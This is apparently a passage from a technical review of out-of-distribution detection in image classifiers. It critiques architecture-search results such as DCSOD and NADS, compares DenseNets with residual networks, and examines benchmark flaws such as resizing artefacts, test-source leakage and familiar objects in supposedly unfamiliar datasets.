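Fu and colleagues do not describe a separate procedure for training teachers without outliers. If they used the same teachers for both sets of results, the student benefited indirectly from the outlier images, by imitating probabilities that those images had helped to shape. Comparing it with networks that had no such help would then be misleading. Elsewhere, however, they mention only CIFAR images when describing the candidates' first training, so they may have used separate teachers.

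Even if the teachers were trained with outliers, much of the jump would remain unexplained. On this task, outlier exposure improved the six other networks by only 1.2 to 2.4 points, to at most 79.5%. Unless some candidates did far better, the student's AUROC of 89.2% was well above that of any single teacher from the first round. Averaging eleven teachers and repeating the process three times may have added several points, but Fu and colleagues don't report the teachers' AUROCs. Publishing these for every round, and repeating the experiment with teachers that have never seen extra images, would show where the improvement comes from.

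### DenseNets with outlier exposure

Other researchers have compared DenseNets with residual networks while studying new scores or training methods. Wu and colleagues trained three architectures with outlier exposure and tested them on five unfamiliar datasets: house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes. The table gives the averages:

| Measure (%) | Wide ResNet-40-2 | ResNet18 | DenseNet-121 |
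|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95, CIFAR-10 as familiar data | 3.36 | 6.35 | 10.79 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 as familiar data | 99.02 | 97.35 | 97.54 |
| FPR95, CIFAR-100 as familiar data | 37.77 | 56.96 | 62.08 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 as familiar data | 92.21 | 90.19 | 86.76 |

DenseNet-121 had the worst FPR95 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, most of its deficit came from iSUN, where it wrongly accepted 22.8% of the scenes, compared with 4.2% for ResNet18. Without iSUN, the average FPR95 would be 7.8% for DenseNet-121 and 6.9% for ResNet18. DenseNet-121 also had a slightly higher average AUROC, so the two models were about equally good on CIFAR-10.

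The evidence against DenseNet-121 is stronger on CIFAR-100, where it had a lower AUROC than ResNet18 on all five unfamiliar datasets. Wu and colleagues also trained the three networks with their own method and with DAL, an earlier refinement of outlier exposure. DenseNet-121 had the worst average FPR95 with both methods on both datasets.

The network's design may be partly to blame. Huang and colleagues built DenseNet-121 for 224 × 224-pixel ImageNet images, and its initial layers shrink an image to a quarter of its width and height before the first dense block. If Wu and colleagues left these layers unchanged, a CIFAR image would be only 8 × 8 pixels when it reached that block. The 100-layer DenseNet in Fu and colleagues' comparison is a version for small images, and its first dense block works at the full 32 × 32 pixels.

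### DenseNets on ImageNet

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared four pretrained ImageNet networks under many scores. RegNet, Wide ResNet and ResNeXt are residual designs. The table gives average AUROC in percent for five of the scores:

| Score | RegNet | DenseNet | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.1 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
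| Energy | 92.8 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.3 | 66.4 | 71.7 | 65.9 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 91.7 | 72.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

DenseNet had the lowest AUROC under eight of the eleven existing scores that Park and colleagues tested, but the ranking depends on the score. RegNet, for example, was much better than the other three networks under most scores but the worst under ASH, which removes small feature values and simplifies the rest.

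If dense connections help by preserving early features, DenseNet should have done relatively well under the distance-based scores. Instead, it was the worst network when the score was the distance to the nearest training images, 12.5 points behind the next-worst, its largest deficit under any of the five scores. With the Mahalanobis score, it was slightly ahead of ResNeXt but far behind RegNet.

The early features may even have worsened the separation, because a plain distance can give considerable weight to features that the classifier almost ignores, and these may vary a lot among familiar images. The four networks could differ in size, accuracy and training, so the comparison doesn't show that dense wiring caused the poor results, though it does make a large, general benefit seem unlikely.

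*Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (Srivastava, Jain and Thigle, 2022) tested several pretrained networks with MSP. Dual Path Network 98, a hybrid of ResNet and DenseNet that uses both kinds of connection, had the highest AUROC and the highest area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). AUPR summarises the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar as the detector catches more of the unfamiliar images.

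However, ResNet-101 had the best FPR95. Srivastava and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as the class to detect, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. This reverses the usual definition, so their values can't be compared with those above.

With ODIN instead of MSP, Dual Path Network 98 no longer led on any of the three measures. ResNet-152 had the highest AUROC, ResNeXt-101 the lowest FPR95, and VGG-16, which has no skip connections, the highest AUPR. Srivastava and colleagues tried several ODIN settings on ImageNet-O itself and reported the best, which may have helped some networks more than others. ImageNet-O's images are also especially hard for ResNet-50 and perhaps for similar networks, which would give a hybrid like Dual Path Network 98 an advantage.

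In a comparison by Liang and colleagues, a DenseNet was better than a Wide ResNet at detecting photographs but worse at detecting noise with MSP. Across the studies, DenseNets do well in some comparisons and badly in others, and no study isolates the effect of the dense connections from the networks' other differences.

### A controlled test of density

A proper test would vary the number of dense connections while keeping size and training the same. *How does topology influence gradient propagation and model performance of deep networks* (Bhardwaj, Li and Marculescu, 2019) studies accuracy using networks that would suit this test. Each network has three cells, and each cell is a chain of layers with extra links. These links add randomly selected feature maps from earlier layers in the cell to each layer's normal input. The density ρ is the share of possible extra links that are present,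 so it is 0 for a plain chain and 1 for a DenseNet.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained many such networks, with three seeds for each convolutional one. They summarise the wiring in a quantity called NN-Mass, which for each cell is

width × depth × density,

added up over the cells. Among CIFAR-10 networks of one width, the logarithm of NN-Mass explained 84% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 76% for the number of weights. Among wider networks, the figures were 90% and 14%. Wiring can therefore predict accuracy better than size does, at least among networks of equal width.

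The same networks could show whether density affects detection beyond its effect on accuracy. At a width of 32, a cell with 10 layers and a density of 0.6 has the same NN-Mass (192) as one with 20 layers and a density of 0.3, so networks built from them should be about equally accurate. If the denser one consistently had a higher AUROC, something other than accuracy would have to explain it. That could be depth rather than density, so the experiment would also need networks of equal depth.

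The main comparison could use five densities from 0 to 1, with 20 networks at each. The denser networks would have narrower layers, so that all networks had the same number of weights. At densities between 0 and 1, every network would have a different random wiring, while at the two extremes only the seeds would differ. If AUROC varied as little among networks of the same density as it did between Ray's seeds, 20 networks per density would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 points between two densities.

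Training each of these 100 networks for 300 epochs on all the familiar images would take as many passes through the data as 3,000 of DCSOD's short runs. Repeating the training with a fixed group of teachers would bring the total to the equivalent of 6,000 short runs, still below the roughly 8,000 in DCSOD's search. The tests should include near-OOD and far-OOD images, with at least one score based on logits and one based on distances.

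Two further variants would help explain any benefit from dense connections. One would add features instead of concatenating them. The other would link the first cell directly to the classifier, which neither DCSOD nor a standard DenseNet allows. If the benefit comes from early features, this link should improve detection more than extra links within the last cell. If AUROC stayed the same at every density but rose whenever the networks learned from teachers, DCSOD's gains would be evidence for distillation rather than for dense connections.

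## Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

Fu and colleagues tested DCSOD only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ardywibowo and colleagues tested NADS on 21 pairs of datasets, but many of these were easy. NADS and outlier exposure both had an AUROC above 97.5% on ten pairs, including every pair with handwritten digits or house numbers as the familiar data and both pairs of CIFAR-10 with random noise.

Tests this easy can expose broken detectors, even though they can't rank good ones. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested many detectors on synthetic images designed to reveal specific weaknesses, such as those that might matter when a camera fails. A surprising number struggled, particularly some that worked well on natural photographs.

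### Detection without a neural network

*CSI* (2020) introduces a score that needs no network at all. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all neighbouring pixels i and j,

and compares the total with the average for the training images. The further an image is from that average in either direction, the less familiar it counts as. The score measures only how smooth an image is, so it can't recognise any object. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it had these AUROCs:

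| Unfamiliar data | AUROC of the smoothness score (%) |
|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, usual resized version | 95.7 |
| ImageNet photographs, usual resized version | 90.5 |
| SVHN | 85.9 |
| ImageNet photographs, resized correctly | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 |
| LSUN scenes, resized correctly | 44.1 |

In the NADS paper, a hand-designed classifier with MSP reached 89.5% on house numbers, less than four points above the smoothness score. The two resized datasets are easy because a faulty resizing method left artificial noise in the images. When *CSI* resized the photographs properly, the smoothness score was no better than guessing.

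Other researchers have found the same fault. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls the published results on LSUN "greatly overestimated". *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) reports that existing detectors wrongly accept unusually few LSUN images when the images are resized by copying the nearest pixel, the crudest method. In *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), which uses a more careful method, LSUN scenes are harder to detect than house numbers or textures.

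Ordinary resizing also leaves traces that a network can learn. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) shrank photographs to 224 × 224 pixels, enlarged them again and subtracted the originals, which left only the distortions. It trained three networks to tell which collection a picture came from. The networks were right 88% to 89% of the time with the distortions alone, compared with 84% to 87% with the photographs.

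Such traces may have contributed to the near-perfect results of NADS on scene photographs. Another reason to doubt those results is that Places365 includes scenes, such as harbours and airfields, that often contain ships and aeroplanes, which are CIFAR-10 classes. NADS rejected practically every scene, so it was probably responding to something other than the objects. That is correct if the aim is to detect images from a different source, but not if the aim is to detect objects the classifier doesn't know.

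### Why CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are harder to separate

Both CIFAR datasets come from the same larger collection of tiny photographs, and their images have the same size and style, so a detector has to rely mostly on what the pictures show. The smoothness score performs close to chance on this pair. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tried the task themselves by judging whether random images from the two datasets belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. Their AUROC was 96%, which they consider a rough estimate rather than the best a person could do.

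Whether a dataset is near or far depends on the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP to measure how far each unfamiliar dataset was from the training data, then sorted the datasets into near, middle and far groups. House numbers fell into the middle group for both CIFAR datasets but into the far group for Tiny ImageNet.

A test can be harder still if the familiar and unfamiliar classes come from the same dataset. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five as unfamiliar. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 82% on this test and 74% when CIFAR-100 was split in half in the same way. Both tests need only data that the search studies already used.

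### When a search sees the test source

A search that ranks candidates by their AUROC on CIFAR-100 favours architectures good at rejecting CIFAR-100 images in particular. Holding out some CIFAR-100 images for the final test guards against architectures that scored well by luck on the images used in the search. But the held-out images have the same classes and style, so success on them may not extend to images from other sources.

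A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a candidate's AUROC depends on its general ability and on how well it suits the source, and that these vary independently between candidates, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 2,000 candidates will then beat the average by about 4.9 points on the source used for ranking, but by only about 2.4 points on a new source, because its suitability for the first source no longer helps. Testing it on the first source would make the gain look twice as large, even if training runs did not vary.

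Fu and colleagues evaluate DCSOD's candidates on a validation set, but they don't say which unfamiliar images it contains. They judge the neural predictor on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, so its training scores almost certainly came from the same pair of datasets as the final test. The individual images may have been different, since Fu and colleagues distinguish between validation and test data.

The overlap affects training as well as the choice of architecture, so both may be fitted to CIFAR-100. Fu and colleagues used the same validation scores to choose which candidates became teachers in each round, so the final network learned from teachers chosen for rejecting CIFAR-100. They also used validation data to set the weights in the training loss.

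NADS avoids this problem because its search uses only familiar images. Wang and colleagues only partly avoid it, because they used FashionMNIST to help set the strength of their artificial anomalies.

Fort and colleagues found that a few labelled images from the test source can improve detection. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the test source, their best detector had an AUROC of about 96%. Training with one labelled image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes raised this to 98.7%, and ten images per class raised it to 99.5%. DCSOD's search uses such images less directly, to choose an architecture rather than to train one, but it makes thousands of comparisons with them.

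A sound protocol for a search on CIFAR-10 could work as follows:

1. Divide the CIFAR-100 classes into a search group and a test group. CIFAR-100 arranges its classes in 20 families of related classes, and each family should stay together. Otherwise the search might use buses and the test pickup trucks, which belong to the same family.
2. Use only the search group to choose the architecture, the teachers and every setting.
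3. Train the selected network, then test it on the other group and on correctly resized photographs from another collection.
4. Give some randomly chosen architectures the same training and the same tests.
5. Exchange the two groups and repeat the search.

If the selected network beats the random ones by three points on the search group but by only one on the test group, most of its advantage is specific to the search group. The extra tests take little compute because the candidates don't need retraining to classify new images. Repeating the search with the groups exchanged takes more compute if it uses distillation, since different candidates may become teachers. A first check for DCSOD would be to run the finished network on sources that the search never used, which requires no training.

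### Outliers from a withdrawn dataset

The images used for outlier exposure should also come from a different source than the test images. Fu and colleagues took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators had withdrawn in 2020 because it contained offensive pictures and labels. Other researchers therefore can't get the collection from its creators to repeat DCSOD's best results.

The collection is also an unusually favourable choice for this test because both CIFAR datasets were drawn from it. Even with the CIFAR images removed, it could contain other pictures of the same kinds of objects. A network might learn to be unsure about pickup trucks during training and then be tested on different pickup trucks. Țifrea and colleagues argue that outlier exposure works well only when its training images resemble the unfamiliar images in the test.

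All the networks that Fu and colleagues trained with extra images had this advantage, so it doesn't invalidate the comparison between them. But their AUROCs could be lower with another outlier set or with unfamiliar images from another source. A study that replaces the withdrawn collection would also have to retrain the baselines.

### Was DCSOD's result a record?

Fu and colleagues claim the best result on the CIFAR benchmark, with leads of 0.8 and 1.1 points over ERD, the method of Țifrea and colleagues. But ERD solves a different problem, because it assumes the user has already collected an unlabelled mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, as a hospital might after a week of taking X-rays during an outbreak of a new disease. In the experiments, half of these images were unfamiliar and came from the same source as the unfamiliar images in the test.

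ERD gives every unlabelled image the same label, such as "cat", and trains a network on them together with the correctly labelled images. Training stops when accuracy on familiar validation images begins to fall. By then, the network classifies the unfamiliar images as cats, but it still classifies most unlabelled dogs as dogs because the correctly labelled dogs counteract the false label. ERD trains other networks in the same way with "ship", "frog" and so on.

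To judge a new image, ERD compares the class probabilities p and q from each pair of networks,

disagreement = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

and averages over the pairs. If all the networks are certain that the image shows a dog, the result is 0. If one is certain of a cat, another of a ship and another of a frog, it is 1, and ERD treats the image as unfamiliar.

The leads that Fu and colleagues report for DCSOD match a comparison with ERD++, a version of ERD that takes more compute because it trains every network from scratch. Țifrea and colleagues round ERD++'s AUROCs to two decimals, 0.95 and 0.94, so DCSOD's unrounded leads could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3 points in the first case and from 0.6 to 1.6 points in the second.

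The two methods also use different information. ERD++ learns from unlabelled images that include the unfamiliar test classes. DCSOD trains on known outliers and almost certainly uses images from the test source to rank its candidates. Comparing them therefore can't show which method would detect unfamiliar images better if it had no information about them beforehand.

Higher scores already existed. The table in which Țifrea and colleagues list ERD++ also contains the results of Fort and colleagues, who took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, trained them further on CIFAR and used the Mahalanobis score. In the table below, AUROCs are in percent and each column heading names the familiar dataset:

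| Network or method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCSOD | 95.8 | 95.1 | 80 Million Tiny Images |
| ERD++ | 95 | 94 | Unlabelled mix that includes the test classes |
| Large ResNet (BiT) | 94.6 | 90.1 | ImageNet-21k |
| MLP-Mixer | 97.9 | 95.3 | ImageNet-21k |
| ResNet-50 joined to a vision transformer | 98.5 | 96.2 | ImageNet-21k |

Fu and colleagues describe ERD in their main text as the best existing method for convolutional networks. That claim is defensible, but their abstract omits the restriction to convolutional networks. The large ResNet had the same pretraining data as the two networks below it and did much worse on CIFAR-100, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the high scores. MLP-Mixer uses neither convolution nor attention, so attention isn't essential for high scores.

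The pretrained networks had an advantage because ImageNet-21k contains the CIFAR classes. Țifrea and colleagues tested a smaller pretrained transformer on other kinds of image and found it much less reliable. With the digits 0 to 4 from SVHN as the familiar classes and 5 to 9 as the unfamiliar ones, it had an AUROC of 89%, compared with 96% for ERD++. On one pair of eye-scan datasets, its AUROC was 61%, compared with 100% for ERD++. Neither method did much better than chance on one test with X-rays of unfamiliar diseases.

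By 2021, the best AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data was within 1.5 points of perfect, and a gain of a few tenths on this pair now means little. Some recent work has moved away from naming a single best score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) report groups of scores that are statistically indistinguishable from the best, and Krumpl and colleagues (2026) found that no score was best for all training methods. Easy tests are still used, however. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) takes networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tests them on images of house numbers and Places365, which it describes as standard benchmarks with very different content.

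### Familiar objects among the unfamiliar images

Larger images and more classes don't necessarily make a better benchmark. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the datasets that researchers commonly use as unfamiliar data for ImageNet classifiers. Many images showed one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

| Supposedly unfamiliar dataset | Images with a familiar object (%) |
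|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Vaze and colleagues' easy set | 53.4 |
| Vaze and colleagues' hard set | 41.6 |
| Galil and colleagues' set | 38.2 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Sometimes a whole class overlaps, as with hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. In other cases, an object from an ImageNet class happens to be in the picture, such as the zebras in the "striped" class of Textures.

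Such images distort both of the usual measures. Suppose a perfect detector gives the 59.5% of Places images that contain familiar objects the same distribution of scores as ImageNet images. It can do no better than chance on those images, so its AUROC is only 0.405 × 100% + 0.595 × 50% = 70%. It also accepts 95% of them at the usual threshold, which gives an FPR95 of 57%.

The error hurts good classifiers most. In one example, a vision transformer confidently recognised oranges in the background of a picture of a flying fox. A ResNet-50 missed the oranges and guessed, with low confidence, that the animal was a squirrel monkey. Orange is an ImageNet class and flying fox isn't, so the benchmark counted the transformer's correct answer as a mistake and rewarded the ResNet's low confidence. Removing images like this also improved the Mahalanobis score more than MSP on each of the four datasets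 Bitterwolf and colleagues compared, so the contamination had hidden part of the difference between the scores.

This contamination affects the evidence on whether accurate networks are better detectors, much of which comes from the sets of Vaze and colleagues and Galil and colleagues. It penalises strong classifiers, so the true correlation between accuracy and detection may be higher than measured. It could also explain why Galil and colleagues found a weaker correlation at their hardest levels, which they built from the classes on which a network was most confident. Those classes probably include some that are full of familiar objects.

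Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled a cleaner dataset, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They looked at every image and discarded any that showed an ImageNet class or that they were unsure about. On NINCO, many newer scores did not consistently improve on MSP.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) point out in *ImageNet-OOD* that most images in such collections come from outside ImageNet, so a detector might react to a different style rather than a new class. Their dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, all from ImageNet-21k, which was collected the same way as the familiar images. They removed classes that contain or belong to a familiar one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things because ImageNet's hierarchy classifies them inconsistently, so the dataset can't test whether a network detects an unknown animal.

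Yang and colleagues used this dataset to separate the effects of style and class. They compared its images with drawings and other renditions of familiar classes, matched for their distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph. Newer scores such as energy and ReAct were more sensitive to the change of style than to a new class. They were hardly better than MSP on the new classes alone. An architecture search guided by images from a different source could therefore select networks that detect a change of style but are no better at detecting new objects.

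The OpenOOD benchmark, including version 1.5, addresses the lack of common tests. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe it as standardising large-scale evaluation with fixed near and far datasets and reporting AUROC and FPR95. Its results showed that the best detector changes from one benchmark to another. An architecture search could adopt the same tests, provided it does not use their out-of-distribution images to rank candidates.

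### Recording every architecture in a search space

A tabular benchmark lists the results of every architecture in a search space, so researchers can test a search method by looking up scores instead of training networks. NATS-Bench, which Dong and colleagues used to compare shared and separate weights, covers 6,466 distinct wirings and 32,768 combinations of layer widths. Each was trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, for a total of 117,702 networks.

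In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured how well the confidence of all these networks matches their accuracy. The networks' calibration rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were only weakly related, even though the two datasets contain similar images. Among the 1,000 most accurate architectures, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were negatively correlated. If the same is true of out-of-distribution detection, an architecture found with one familiar dataset may be no use for another.

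Researchers have built similar tables for robustness. Jung and colleagues tested the NATS-Bench wirings on corrupted images and on images altered to cause errors. NAS-RobBench-201 covers the same wirings after adversarial training.

Tao and colleagues' data already include part of a table for OOD detection. For the wirings trained on CIFAR-10, they recorded the area under the curve with house numbers and with noisy CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar data. These values were strongly correlated with calibration error among the 1,000 most accurate networks but unrelated to it across the whole space, so calibration is not a safe substitute for measuring detection directly.

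Neither source tests detection of unknown classes in otherwise similar images. House numbers are easy to tell from CIFAR-10 images by smoothness alone, and the noisy images still show CIFAR-10 classes. A fuller table would need correctly resized photographs, a few simple synthetic images and near-OOD sources such as CIFAR-100. It would also need several detection scores, including at least one based on logits and one based on features, and several seeds per architecture, since detection can vary considerably between training runs.

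Much of this would take little compute, because the networks are already trained and researchers would only have to run them on more images. Saving the logits would let researchers compute new logit-based scores later. For the 6,466 wirings trained on CIFAR-10 from three seeds, the logits for 90,000 test images would take up about 35 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Feature-based scores would need more storage.

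Researchers could then measure how far a search overfits its source. They could take the best architecture on each source and look up its rank on all the others. Kendall's tau between the rankings would show whether architectures that reject CIFAR-100 well also reject other unfamiliar classes well. Studying dense connections would require a table for a different search space, because NATS-Bench sums feature maps where connections meet instead of concatenating them.
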